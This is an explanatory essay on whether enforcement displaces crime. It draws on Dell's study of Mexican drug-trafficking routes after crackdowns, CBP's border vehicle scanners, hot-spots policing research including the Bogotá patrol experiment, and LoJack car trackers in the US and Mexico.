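Here *W* is 1 if the PAN won and 0 if it lost, and *M* is its margin. The terms with *M* allow killings to vary with the margin on each side, so *b* is the jump in killings where a loss becomes a win.

Dell estimates *b* at 33 additional drug-related killings per 100,000 residents a year during the mayor's three-year term. Such killings doubled in towns the PAN narrowly lost and rose to 5.5 times their earlier level in towns it narrowly won. More than 85% of drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing each other. The increase was concentrated in towns that one major trafficking organisation controlled and that bordered a rival's territory, which suggests that crackdowns weakened the local organisation and its rivals then attacked.

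Arrests of high-level traffickers, though rare, were about twice as common after a narrow PAN win. Judged by arrests, these crackdowns would have looked successful.

Dell had no data on where troops went, so the evidence that PAN mayors brought crackdowns rests indirectly on those arrests and a rise in deaths in clashes with police. She also couldn't entirely rule out differences in corruption between the parties as an explanation. But a change of mayor alone doesn't explain the result, because killings did not jump when power passed between the two other main parties.

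### Predicting the next route

In Dell's basic model, each municipality that produces drugs sends one load by the shortest road to a US border crossing or a major Mexican port. When a PAN mayor takes office after a close win, the model closes that municipality's roads and finds the next shortest route. It ignores landslide wins because whatever caused the landslide might also have affected trafficking nearby.

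Suppose an invented poppy-growing district has two roads to the border. The western road is 400 km long and runs through Alba and then neighboring Brisa. The eastern road is 460 km long and runs through Cobre, far from both. All 40 loads a month take the western road. Then the PAN narrowly wins in Alba, and the new mayor calls in federal forces. If nobody can get through Alba, the eastern road becomes the cheapest route, and the model predicts that all 40 loads will go through Cobre. If police there find one load in 20, seizures should rise from none to about two a month.

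Brisa should lose its traffic, so an analyst who looked for displacement only in the towns next to Alba would find less trafficking in Brisa and might report a diffusion of benefits.

The model can also predict that traffic stays on the same route after a crackdown. In a later version, Dell estimated that a crackdown roughly tripled the cost of using a road. If 25 km of the western road lie inside Alba, tripling their cost is like adding 50 km. The western route then costs the equivalent of 450 km and is still cheaper than the eastern one. If 40 km lie inside Alba, the western route costs the equivalent of 480 km and the traffic moves to Cobre.

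Mayors took office at different times, so the predicted routes changed from month to month. Dell excluded municipalities with close elections of their own and compared each of the remaining 1,869 with itself over about three years, as it gained or lost a predicted route. When a municipality gained a predicted route, the chance that police seized Mexican-produced drugs there in a given month rose from 5.4% to 7.0%. The chance of at least one drug-related killing rose from 4.8% to 6.2%.

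Police might simply have searched harder in those places. Dell checked this by looking at cocaine, which comes into Mexico from abroad and generally travels on different roads. Harder searching should have turned up more cocaine too, but cocaine seizures didn't change. She also simulated crackdowns in randomly chosen towns 1,000 times, recalculating the routes each time. The real estimate for the value of seizures was more than three standard deviations above the average from these simulations. Her road model also did better than the method the analyst in the example would have used, which counts every municipality bordering a crackdown as affected. With that method, she found no significant link with seizures or killings.

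The effect on killings along the new routes is less certain. The basic model gives 0.54 more killings per 100,000 residents for each additional route, with a margin of error that just includes zero. A version in which border crossings become more costly as more traffickers use them gives about 1.9 more for a municipality that gains a route, and that estimate is clearly above zero.

Dell roughly calculates that the direct effect of crackdowns on violence was about 30 times as large as the spillover, although the model probably misses some places where traffic moved. Unlike in the Arizona desert, where the harm appeared mostly on the routes people switched to, most of the additional deaths in Mexico were in the towns with crackdowns. An evaluation of only those towns would therefore have caught most of the harm, provided it counted killings.

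### What seizures and killings can show

Dell never observed the traffic directly, and seizures, like the offences that rangers find, depend partly on how hard people search. She therefore didn't compare seizures inside the crackdown towns, where police had changed how they worked. She also didn't estimate what share of the drugs moved to other routes and what share disappeared from the market, because nobody knew how much each road had carried before. She thinks a large, lasting fall in supply is unlikely, partly because Mexican heroin became more common in the United States during the crackdown.

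Dell's best-known figure for diversion, an 18% rise in the value of seizures on a new route, deserves less weight than the monthly chances of a seizure. She used the logarithm of the value and entered zero for months without a seizure, so the percentage would change if she measured in pesos instead of dollars. The link between new routes and seizure value was also no longer significant when she added elections up to 2010.

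Violence has causes other than enforcement. *The Violent Consequences of Trade-Induced Worker Displacement in Mexico* (Dell, Feigenberg and Teshima, 2019) found that cocaine trafficking and violence increased where competition from China had destroyed factory jobs. The 2015 study compares municipalities within the same state and month, which removes the effect of statewide shocks. Local factory closures would distort its result only if they tended to coincide with new predicted routes.

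Dell also estimated that crackdowns caused at least half of the rise in Mexican homicides, which is a bigger claim because it extends the result from close elections to the whole country. When she included every election with a PAN candidate, the effect on drug-related killings was positive but not statistically significant.

Researchers already disagreed about the effect of the crackdown before Dell published. Some had paired similar places with and without military operations and concluded that the operations raised deaths. Rosas (2012), in *Los números de la guerra*, argued that such methods didn't support a clear conclusion. Pairing works only if the researcher knows every way the places differ, whereas close elections make them similar even in ways nobody measured.

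*Fuelling Organised Crime* (Battiston, Daniele and colleagues, 2024) also uses close elections, and finds that illegal taps on oil pipelines increased more where the PAN had narrowly won than where it had narrowly lost. Traffickers had responded to the crackdown by moving into another crime as well as onto other roads. Dell's model would miss the move into oil theft because it follows only drugs.

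Later work also supports predicting routes from roads. In *NAFTA and drug-related violence in Mexico*, Hidalgo, Hornung and Selaya (2025) mapped the cheapest paths from places with a history of trafficking to US land crossings. After the North American Free Trade Agreement took effect in 1994, homicides on those paths rose by 2.1 per 100,000, or 26%, compared with places off them. This is evidence that maps of the cheapest paths can locate the violence, but the increase followed a trade agreement rather than a change in enforcement, so it doesn't test whether crackdowns divert traffic.

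Dell also used her model to find where enforcement would hurt traffickers most. Tripling the cost of using 25 well-chosen stretches of road would raise traffickers' total costs by 17%. These weren't the 25 busiest stretches, because a checkpoint on a busy road does little if traffickers have an easy detour. On 15% of stretches, enforcement could lower traffickers' total costs by spreading out loads that had crowded onto the same routes.

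### Vehicle scanners at US crossings

The same questions arise at the US border, where CBP is installing X-ray portals that cars and trucks drive through before reaching an officer's booth. Another officer studies the image and can send the vehicle for a search. In 2023 CBP awarded three contracts for algorithms that would help officers spot anomalies in the images. A 2021 law required the agency to plan for scanning every vehicle at land crossings by 2027. GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) reports that CBP scanned 8% of passenger vehicles at the Mexican border in fiscal 2024, up from 2% in 2020, and 27% of commercial vehicles, up from 16%.

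CBP's expansion plan left out nine crossings that carried 38% of the passenger vehicles entering from Mexico. Two of them, San Ysidro and Otay Mesa in California, are the busiest in the country. Officials said the three busiest of the nine lacked the space for portals.

If the plan succeeded everywhere else, CBP would scan every car at the other crossings and none at these nine, for an overall scanning rate of 62%. Scanning a random 62% of cars at every crossing would produce the same rate, but a smuggler would then face a 62% chance of a scan wherever he crossed. Under the plan, he could avoid the portals by choosing one of the nine. If a portal raises the chance of losing a $200,000 load by ten percentage points (both figures are invented), avoiding it is worth $20,000 to him, enough to pay for a very long drive to one of those crossings.

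Officers at the nine crossings can still question drivers, use dogs and search vehicles, and San Ysidro has a large scanner for cars that officers pull aside. A smuggler who changes crossings may also have to pass through a rival's territory. But smugglers may not need to change crossings at all, because drivers can decline the scan by taking an opt-out lane. Local officials then decide how to inspect the vehicle.

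GAO didn't test whether smugglers switch crossings. Dell's results make it plausible that they do, since traffic in Mexico moved when a town became harder to pass through. Her model also fitted the data best when crowding at US entry points deterred traffickers almost as much as distance did, which suggests that conditions at the border affect their choice of crossing. But her data predate the scanner programme's expansion and cover marijuana, heroin and methamphetamine, not fentanyl.

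A rise in seizures at crossings without portals when portals open elsewhere would be evidence of diversion. Large seizures at the nine crossings would not be enough to prove it. In fiscal 2020, before CBP had installed most of the portals, scans of cars that officers had pulled aside at San Ysidro, Otay Mesa and Nogales covered less than 1% of passenger traffic but already accounted for nearly 40% of all seizures at land crossings.

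The delays in CBP's programme could help researchers look for that rise. Slow contractors and equipment that failed in heat, sand and wind affected when portals opened, and smugglers had no influence over either. A model like Dell's could predict which crossing would receive the diverted loads. Researchers could then see whether officers there, working as before, found more drugs. They would also need to check for an increase in killings in the Mexican towns on the way, which an evaluation that stopped at the border would miss.

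In fiscal 2024, CBP sent almost 28,000 passenger vehicles for further inspection after scans by its new portals. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the passenger portals contributed to 48 seizures. CBP's performance data don't show whether seizures were so few because smugglers had given up or moved, because officers were missing drugs in the images, or because few cars carried any.

In 2015 CBP set three main performance requirements for its scanners. They were to be available 95% of the time, inspect all "high-risk" commercial vehicles and cargo, and inspect all "targeted" containers, cargo and mail. In fiscal 2024 only 51% of the large scanners met the availability target. CBP had never reported results for the two inspection requirements, because officials didn't know what "high-risk" and "targeted" meant.

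The availability figures may be unreliable. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Dinged on Port of Entry Inspections in OIG Report* summarises a review by DHS's inspector general, which found that 166 of 361 large scanners on the Mexican border had been out of order at some point between fiscal 2019 and 2023, some for as long as 344 days. CBP had also failed to keep accurate records of how much it used the scanners.

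After GAO asked CBP to define its requirements, the agency replaced the two unclear ones with average downtime and average time between failures. GAO accepted this and closed its recommendation. The new measures are useful for holding a repair contractor to account, but all three requirements now concern whether a machine is running. CBP's Compliance Examination programme uses sample checks to measure how well inspections at ports of entry work, but it is not operating in fiscal 2026, and officials told GAO they didn't know when it would resume.

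GAO's recommendation on the nine crossings was still open in July 2026. CBP planned to begin testing a fix for interference between portals and radiation detectors at a large crossing by the end of the year. It will consider putting scanners behind the booths where there is no room in front of them. It expects to update its deployment plans by September 2028, after the 2027 date in the law.

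## Police patrols at crime hot spots

Drug traffickers in Mexico moved to other roads because they had loads to deliver and other roads to use. Much of the crime in a city is committed by less determined people, and studies of police patrols provide the strongest evidence that enforcement doesn't always move harm elsewhere.

About half of all criminal events happen at a small number of corners, blocks, bars and shops, which criminologists call hot spots. Hot spots policing means sending officers to those places more often, or having them change conditions that help offenders, such as bad lighting. More than 90% of US police agencies use some version of it, according to *Improving Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. A long-standing objection is that offenders will move to nearby places.

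### What the reviews found

Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 65 studies, some of which tested more than one tactic, with noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder reported in 62 of the 78 tests. In 27 of the studies, researchers randomly chose which hot spots received extra policing. The other 38 had no random assignment and compared policed places with places that were similar or had ordinary policing.

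To combine the results, the reviewers converted them to a common scale. Where a study gave crime counts, their formula amounts to

effect size = −(√3/π) × ln[(*T*₁/*T*₀) / (*C*₁/*C*₀)]

*T*₀ and *T*₁ are the crimes at the policed places before the scheme and during or after it, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ are the crimes at the comparison places. If crime falls from 100 to 79 at the policed places and doesn't change at the comparison places, the effect size is 0.13. The average was 0.132, so a typical scheme cut crime by about a fifth relative to the comparison places. The randomised trials averaged 0.109, or about 18%. Studies in journals reported much larger effects than theses, reports and working papers did (0.200 against 0.060), as we would expect if disappointing results were harder to publish. When the reviewers adjusted for studies that seemed to be missing, the average was still 0.103.

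The review treated displacement and diffusion of benefits as two ends of one scale, comparing the areas around policed places with the areas around comparison places. Of the 40 tests for which an effect size could be calculated, 29 leaned towards diffusion and 11 towards displacement. The average effect size was 0.086 in favour of diffusion, which corresponds to a fall of about 14% in nearby crime. Only one study, a trial of foot patrols in Philadelphia, found statistically significant displacement. Violent street crime on the patrolled beats there fell by 23%, which more than offset the rise nearby.

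Individual cities varied a good deal:

| City and tactic | At the targeted places | Nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires, police guards at Jewish centres after a terrorist attack | Vehicle thefts fell 75% | No displacement or diffusion within two blocks |
| Los Angeles, crackdown on homeless encampments | Violent crime fell 39% | Diffusion |
| Jacksonville, problem-solving at violent hot spots | Street violence fell 33% | Some displacement |
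| Newark, saturation patrols | Violence fell 30% | Diffusion for violence overall, displacement for robbery |
| Sacramento, extra patrols | Emergency calls and serious crime fell | Some displacement |

In Newark, robbery moved to the surrounding block and to the hours when the patrols were off duty. An evaluator who looked only at total violence would have reported that the benefits spread.

The earlier review by Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), which found diffusion somewhat more likely than displacement, based its averages on 16 studies. Reviews of other kinds of policing had similar findings. One, of 43 studies of schemes in areas larger than hot spots, found that displacement was uncommon. Another, of 56 studies of efforts to reduce disorder, found that crime also fell in surrounding areas. More recently, a long-running programme in Dallas cut violent crime at its targeted hot spots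 by 11% in its first year, without evidence of displacement, according to *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025), a paper on police crackdowns in Fortaleza, Brazil.

These findings rule out the idea that crime always moves, but the averages need some caution. Researchers did not measure displacement in 32 of the 78 tests, and in most of the others they looked only at adjacent blocks. Few researchers checked whether crime had moved to other hours. The three largest diffusion effects came from studies without random assignment, where it is harder to tell whether a benefit spread or crime fell generally.

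### Looking for displacement in Jersey City

Most of these researchers were mainly testing whether policing worked, and also checked for displacement. In Jersey City, New Jersey, David Weisburd and colleagues designed a study specifically to measure displacement. They chose a drug market and a street-prostitution site where police would concentrate for six months. Over nine months, observers counted prostitution and drug dealing at the sites and up to two blocks away. The researchers adjusted the counts for citywide trends.

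Prostitution fell by 45% at one site and drug dealing by 58% at the other. Both also fell in the surrounding blocks, with effect sizes of 0.395 around the prostitution site and 0.124 around the drug market. Researchers spent time with people on the street and interviewed arrested offenders, and these accounts confirmed that offenders had not moved into the surrounding blocks.

This is better evidence than a comparison of crime reports, because the observers counted what happened whether or not anyone called the police. But the study covered only two places and compared them with the rest of the city. People who had left for another part of town were also less likely to be arrested near the sites. The researchers dropped a third site, a burglary hot spot, because the police did too little there. Burglary would have been an interesting case, because burglars need no regular customers and can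 work in any street with something worth stealing.

An earlier trial in the same city randomly assigned 28 of 56 drug markets to a crackdown. Afterwards the researchers repeated the method they had used to identify the markets, which could also pick up new ones beyond the neighbouring blocks. They found little evidence of displacement and a modest diffusion of benefits for disorder.

### Why crime may not move

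Offenders come across opportunities in their ordinary lives, on the way to work, a friend's flat or a bar. A thief may know a few streets well but have little idea what is worth stealing, or who is watching, half a mile away. Routine activity theory holds that a crime requires an offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone who would intervene, in the same place at the same time. A patrol that drives an offender three blocks away may therefore leave him without a suitable target.

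Some places also suit crime unusually well. Braga and colleagues describe a badly lit corner with an abandoned building, where dealers can hide their stock, next to a busy road that brings steady customers. Few other corners have all of these features. Dealers in Jersey City had a strong financial motive to carry on, as traffickers in Mexico did, but they needed to be where customers could find them.

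Some crimes have no lasting motive. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, a draft paper on an experiment in Bogotá, cite an estimate by the mayor's office that fights led to 81% of homicides there in 2015. Contract killings accounted for 12% and violent robberies for 5%. If a police officer outside a bar keeps two drunk men from fighting, they may well go home, whereas a contract killer who is deterred will probably try again.

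Economists reason that extra patrols should reduce total crime if offenders make most of their money in a few places, or if a modest rise in the risk of arrest persuades them to stop. If every street is about as profitable as the next and offenders still want to commit crimes, patrols should mostly move crime to other streets.

Even determined offenders may do less harm when they move elsewhere. In Rajasthan, India, police set up roadblocks to catch drunk drivers at 147 of 213 locations, chosen by lottery. Blattman and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that drunk drivers take other routes. But according to Braga and colleagues, night-time accidents fell by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%, so the detours did not cancel the benefit.

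### How much of the gain moved next door

A fall in crime at the target and a rise nearby can both be real, and an evaluator then needs to compare their sizes. Criminologists often use the weighted displacement quotient, which researchers applied, for example, to a police crackdown in Camden, New Jersey. It requires crime counts before and after for three areas: the target *A*, a buffer *B* around it, and a control area *C* too far away for the scheme to affect:

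quotient = (*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) / (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀)

The subscript 0 means before and 1 means after. Dividing by *C* removes changes that affected the whole city. Suppose crime in the target falls from 100 to 70, crime in the buffer rises from 80 to 90, and the control area has 1,000 crimes both times. The numerator is 0.09 − 0.08 = 0.01 and the denominator is 0.07 − 0.10 = −0.03. The quotient is −0.33, so a third of the crime removed from the target moved to the buffer.

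A positive quotient would mean that the buffer had improved too. At −1, crime displaced into the buffer cancels the whole gain in the target, and below −1 the scheme has made matters worse overall. The quotient makes sense only if crime in the target fell relative to the control area, since otherwise there is no gain to cancel.

The quotient depends heavily on the control area. If crimes there had dropped from 1,000 to 900, the same counts in *A* and *B* would give a quotient of −0.9. With a citywide fall of 10%, crimes in the target would have gone from 100 to 90 without any extra policing, so the scheme prevented only 20 crimes there. Crimes in the buffer would have gone from 80 to 72, so it had 18 more than expected. An evaluator who ignored the citywide trend would report that displacement had offset a third of the reduction, when it had offset nearly all of it.

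Chance can also hide displacement. When two counts are this size, random variation alone typically produces a difference of about 13, so the fall of 30 in the target would pass the usual test of statistical significance, but the rise of 10 in the buffer would not. A researcher could correctly report "no significant displacement" even if a third of the crime removed from the target had moved to the buffer.

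The quotient also gives every crime equal weight. In an experiment in the West Midlands of England, calls about street crime and antisocial behaviour fell by 14% in the patrolled areas, with signs that the benefit spread nearby. But a harm index, which gives more weight to serious crimes, rose in the patrolled areas.

### An experiment on 1,919 streets

Enrique Peñalosa became mayor of Bogotá in January 2016 after promising to tackle crime on the city's 750 worst streets. His government agreed to assign the extra policing partly by lottery, which produced one of the largest experiments on hot spots policing to date. Blattman, Green and colleagues published the results in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021).

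The researchers worked with street segments, each a length of street between two junctions. Bogotá has 136,984 of them. Between 2012 and 2015, 2% of the segments accounted for all the murders and a quarter of the other reported crimes. The city started with that 2%, and police commanders then removed about a third and added others they considered worse. The final list had 1,919 segments.

A lottery assigned 756 of these streets to intensive patrols for eight months. Officers were to make at least six more visits a day to each one, lasting about 15 minutes each. Their handheld computers recorded their position about every 30 seconds, so the researchers could check whether they went. Streets in the patrol group received about 169 minutes of police time a day, compared with 92 on the streets not selected. The city hired no additional officers, so the extra time came from other streets. Each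 patrol area had about 130 streets, with no more than two in the patrol group, so the others lost only about a minute of police time a day each.

The city sent contractors to 201 streets, chosen in a second lottery, to repair lights and collect rubbish. Seventy-five streets got both treatments. Contractors repaired most of the lights that needed it, but they cleaned off no graffiti, and residents were barely more likely to say that services had improved.

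Patrols on the chosen streets did their usual work and made no more arrests or drug seizures than on the other streets. Since the police weren't locking up more people, any fall in crime had to come from people staying away or changing their minds. An evaluator who counted arrests would have concluded that the extra patrols achieved nothing, even if crime had fallen.

### Control streets that were too close

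In an experiment this dense, extra patrols can also change crime on nearby streets that don't get them, which makes those streets an unreliable comparison. Suppose every street would have 10 crimes without extra patrols, and patrols cut the figure on one street to 9. If the missing crime moves to the control street next door, that street has 11, and the difference is two crimes, twice the true effect. If the benefit spreads instead and the control street drops to 9.5, the difference is half a crime, half the true effect. This rarely matters when an experiment has a few widely scattered hot spots, but in Bogotá, 705 of the 1,163 streets without extra patrols were within 250 metres of a street that had them.

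Blattman and colleagues dealt with this by drawing rings around each patrolled street, under rules they set in advance:

| Distance from the nearest street with extra patrols | Control streets |
|---|---|
| Under 250 m | 705 |
| 250–500 m | 294 |
| Over 500 m | 164 |

Crime on streets 250 to 500 metres from patrolled streets was not detectably different from crime beyond 500 metres, so the researchers merged the two into one comparison group. They measured the direct effect of patrols by comparing crime on the patrolled streets with this group, and the spillover by comparing it with crime on streets under 250 metres away. Police records for 77,848 ordinary streets within 250 metres of those in the experiment also allowed them to detect very small spillovers.

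Streets in the crowded city centre have a patrolled street nearby under almost any lottery, and they also have a lot of crime. The inner ring would therefore tend to look worse even if patrols had displaced no crime. To correct for this, the researchers simulated the lottery many times to estimate each street's chance of ending up in each group, then weighted each street by the inverse of its chance of being in the group it landed in. A street that lands in the inner ring in 90% of lotteries counts as 1.1 streets when it does, and one that lands there in 25% of lotteries counts as four.

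Neighbouring streets also tend to fall in the same ring, so thousands of streets provide only as much information as a few dozen clusters. Standard formulas would have made the results look more certain than they were, so the researchers used randomization inference. This method assumes that the patrols affected no street, repeats the lottery thousands of times by computer, and calculates the apparent effect of each simulated assignment. If many of these effects are as large as the effect the study found, that effect could easily be luck.

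### What happened to crime in Bogotá

In Blattman and colleagues' January 2019 draft, the comparison streets averaged 0.74 reported crimes in eight months. Extra patrols reduced that by 0.10, or 13%, and the municipal services reduced it by 18%, but neither reduction was statistically significant. Across all the chosen streets, the two measures together prevented about 100 crimes.

Crime seems to have risen nearby. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* estimates the increase at about 872 crimes. Spread evenly over some 77,000 streets, that would be one extra crime for every 90 streets in eight months, too few for residents to notice, but the total far exceeded the 100 crimes prevented. The best estimate in the 2019 draft is that Bogotá had about 800 more reported crimes than it would otherwise have had, a rise of 2%.

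The estimated rise in crime is weak evidence that patrols made things worse, because the margin of error includes no change. It is much better evidence against a large benefit. The published paper finds that the two measures together could have cut total crime by at most 2%. An earlier draft by Blattman and colleagues, revised in 2018, gives a limit of 2–3% and puts the rise at about 1,000 crimes, or 2.6%.

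Property crime accounted for the increase. The 2019 draft estimates 990 more property crimes across the city and 177 fewer violent ones. The fall in violent crime was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two estimates was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief scared off one street still wants money, while a man stopped from starting a fight may not look for another. Their property crime category includes violent robbery, a classification Braga and colleagues criticised, so some of the displaced crimes were muggings.

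The most hopeful result, a citywide fall in homicides and rapes, is also the least certain. The abstract of the 2019 draft reports suggestive evidence of a 5% fall, but the body of the draft reports a fall of 1% in homicides and sexual assaults, or 60 over the eight months, which was not statistically significant. J-PAL repeats the 5% figure, as did Santiago Tobón, one of the researchers, in an interview after publication. The abstract of the published paper doesn't mention homicide or rape.

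If the patrols did prevent 60 homicides and sexual assaults, they may have reduced total harm in Bogotá even though total crime rose. Counting only those crimes and the 990 additional property crimes, harm would have fallen if one homicide or sexual assault did as much harm as 17 thefts or robberies, and most people would say that it does far more. However, the evidence for the fall of 60 is too weak to conclude that the patrols reduced harm.

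The 75 streets that got both patrols and services had the largest reduction in crime. It was 57% in the drafts and 45.6% in the published paper, according to CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a summary from a policing research centre at George Mason University. By chance, these streets began with more crime than the others. In the drafts, the result was not statistically significant without the researchers' adjustments for such differences. With so few streets, the result is a reason to test the combination again.

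A later analysis, Zhong's (2024) *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference*, reaches a different conclusion about which crimes moved. Zhong points out that the usual form of randomization inference tests whether patrols had no effect on any street, including the patrolled ones, so a rejection may be due to the direct effect, a spillover or both. Zhong tests only for spillovers. If patrols don't affect neighbouring streets, an unpatrolled street would have had the same crime under any other lottery that also left it unpatrolled. That can't be assumed for a patrolled street, because the patrols may have changed its crime. The test therefore compares only streets that were unpatrolled in both the real and simulated lotteries.

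With this method, Zhong found displacement of violent crime that was significant at the 10% level, a fairly loose standard, and no significant displacement of property crime. The original analysis of the same experiment found the reverse. The two analyses don't strictly contradict each other, because a non-significant result doesn't show that no crime moved. But the claim that patrols displace theft and prevent violence now looks shaky, and so does any advice to reserve them for violent crime.

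### Why small studies and a large one can disagree

Like Bogotá's, a large experiment in Medellín, Colombia's second city, fell short of the reviews' averages. Police chose 967 hot spots out of 37,055 street segments. From May to November 2015 they raised patrols on 384 of them from about an hour a day to at least 105 minutes, according to *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026), a re-analysis of the data. Blattman and colleagues report that the direct effects were small, and that the margin of error for the city as a whole was wide enough to include displacement. Car theft did fall on and near the patrolled streets. One of the experiment's crime measures weights each offence by its average prison sentence, according to *Finite-Sample Valid Randomization Tests for Monotone Spillover Effects* (2025). A homicide therefore counts for much more than a stolen motorbike,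 which brings the measure closer to total harm.

Statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that is really there, explains part of the disagreement. The typical hot spots study had fewer than 30 places in each group, according to Blattman and colleagues, which is too few to rule out large displacement. The displaced crimes can spread too thinly to notice, as in Andresen's example of the nine neighbourhoods. Tobón gives Méndez Beck a similar example in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, in which patrols push ten crimes out of each hot spot and those ten spread evenly among its 20 neighbouring streets. The fall of ten is obvious, but the rise of half a crime on each neighbouring street is easily lost in the usual variation.

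But low power can't explain why the average of many small studies leans towards diffusion. Random errors should go in both directions, so combining 40 tests should cancel most of them. The average must reflect either a real benefit or a bias that pushes the studies in the same direction.

Studies of hot spot patrols could miss displaced crime if they measure only a narrow buffer around each hot spot. Most researchers looked one or two blocks out, or about 100–150 metres. Officers pass through those blocks on their way to a hot spot, and in one English trial, in Peterborough, they found it hard to stay inside the boundaries. Their presence could reduce crime in the buffer while offenders moved a little further away. The study would then record a diffusion of benefits and miss the displacement.

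Bogotá's wider ring should capture more displaced crime, and the researchers detected no extra crime between 250 and 500 metres away compared with streets further out. But if thieves moved to a shopping district across the city, the rings would not show it. Evidence from Rio de Janeiro, where police took control of some favelas (poor, informally built neighbourhoods), suggests that crime sometimes moves in ways that distance doesn't predict. If displaced crime scattered evenly over Bogotá, it would also raise crime in the comparison streets, making the direct effect look larger than it was and the spillover smaller.

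In a Dallas experiment separate from the city's more recent programme, the result depended on the size of the area measured. Researchers used vehicle-tracking technology to help direct more patrol time to 1,006 hot spots, choosing beats at random from the city's 232. Crime at hot spots in the chosen beats fell by 21% compared with hot spots in the other beats, but there was no significant difference in crime across the beats as a whole. The experiment did not measure displacement, so some crime may have moved elsewhere within the beat. The hot spots may also have accounted for too little of each beat's crime to affect the total noticeably.

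The policing in Bogotá may also have differed from that in the Braga review, where 51 of the 65 studies took place in the United States. Bogotá's patrols did more of what they already did, on streets where they already spent an hour and a half a day. In the review, tactics that changed the place, such as dealing with disorder or a problem property, had an average effect of 0.164, compared with 0.108 for extra police presence and enforcement. Offenders can wait for a patrol to leave, but a change such as demolishing a building remains. The pattern in Bogotá was the same when Blattman and colleagues looked only at the streets with the most crime, so the inclusion of some streets with only moderate crime matters less than it might seem.

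The reviews and the Bogotá experiment are probably both partly right. Crime moves less than sceptics feared, particularly where it depends on a special place or a passing quarrel, but studies with narrow buffers and few hot spots have probably missed some of the crime that does move. If crime falls at a hot spot, a police chief deciding whether to add patrols, or to let software direct them, has good reason to expect a benefit there, but the citywide benefit could be much smaller.

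Patrols can cause other harm that crime figures leave out. In Philadelphia, a crackdown on drug corners had one of the largest effects in the review, both at the corners and nearby. It also led to so many arrests that they strained the local courts, and significantly more defendants became fugitives. Only seven of the 65 studies examined how hot spots policing affected residents' relations with the police. They found little evidence of damage, though extra patrols in St Louis County temporarily lowered residents' trust. A further analysis of the Jersey City study found that increased police activity may have made residents feel less safe, even as drug dealing and prostitution declined.

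## Hidden trackers in stolen cars

A LoJack is a radio transmitter about the size of a pack of cards that installers hide somewhere in a car, so a thief can't see it and avoid it as he could a police patrol. It stays silent until the owner reports a theft. Someone then switches it on remotely, and searchers follow the signal to the car. Thieves in the United States couldn't tell which cars had a LoJack, while in Mexico, Ford's dealers advertised which models did. Researchers found that LoJack had opposite effects in the two countries on the theft of cars without it.

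### Hidden protection in American cities

LoJack began in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. The company needed an agreement with the local police in each market, so the system arrived in different cities in different years. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt used these differences in timing in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998). According to *Lojack*, a set of university lecture slides on the study, their data covered 57 cities of more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994 and included figures on local police, incomes, unemployment and age.

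A car with a hidden tracker is as likely to be stolen as the one parked beside it, so all car owners share any fall in theft. Ayres and Levitt found a sharp fall in central cities and a smaller one in the rest of the state. According to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, every three LoJack trackers in a central city prevent one theft a year. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, so there is no sign that car thieves switched to burglary.

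Only about 2% of cars had a LoJack tracker five years after it entered a market. So few could still matter because one thief may steal many cars. In the lecture slides' example, if 3% of cars carry a tracker, a thief who takes 50 cars a year has a 78% chance of taking at least one with a tracker, and a thief who takes 100 has a 95% chance. The signal may then lead police to the "chop shop" where the thief's associates strip cars for parts. In Los Angeles alone, LoJack led police to break up 53 chop shops.

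Judging LoJack by the cars it recovers would miss most of its benefit, which is the thefts it prevents. Police recovered 95% of stolen cars with a LoJack, against roughly 60% of stolen cars overall. In a hypothetical city with 500,000 cars, 10,000 of them with LoJacks, thieves steal 8,000 cars a year. About 160 of the stolen cars would have a LoJack, and police would recover 152 of those instead of 96, a gain of 56 cars. If every three LoJacks prevent one theft, the same 10,000 LoJacks would prevent about 3,300 thefts.

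The size of the effect is uncertain. Theft fell by 50% in Boston after LoJack arrived, by 35% in Newark and by almost 20% in Los Angeles, but those are before-and-after figures from years when crime was changing quickly. LoJack also went to cities with a lot of car theft, 18 thefts a year per 1,000 residents compared with 12 across all 57 cities, and unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway. Police forces that signed up may also have been working harder on car theft in other ways. And although thieves couldn't tell which cars had trackers, they could find out which cities had the system. Any who moved to a city without it would have raised theft in the comparison cities and made LoJack look more effective than it was. Theft also fell in the rest of the state, which is evidence that thieves didn't move to the suburbs, but they could have moved further away.

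### Advertised protection in Mexico

Ford had an exclusive agreement to install LoJack in some of its new cars in Mexico at no charge to the buyer. The program started with the Windstar minivan in the state of Jalisco in 2001, added three states in and around Mexico City in 2002, and eventually included nine models. Anyone who followed the advertising could tell from a car's model, age and state whether it had a tracker.

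Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used every theft reported to Mexican insurers from 1999 to 2004. As in Bogotá, displaced crime could have spoiled the comparison areas, so he compared each group of cars with its own past. In simplified form,

expected thefts = *N* × exp(*m* + *t* + *a* + *b*)

Here *N* is the number of cars at risk, *m* the usual risk for that model in that state, *t* the state's trend, *a* the effect of the car's age, and *b* the change once LoJack arrived. He estimated *b* separately for four groups of cars. For the protected cars, *b* was −0.66. Since exp(−0.66) is 0.52, thefts fell by 48%.

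| Group of cars | Thefts a year before | Estimated change | Range, at two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected cars | 247 | −119 (−48%) | −123 to −115 |
| Same models, states without LoJack | 42 | +22 (+52%) | +12 to +32 |
| Other models, states with LoJack | 3,873 | −298 (−8%) | −770 to +174 |
| Other models, states without LoJack | 824 | +42 (+5%) | −56 to +140 |

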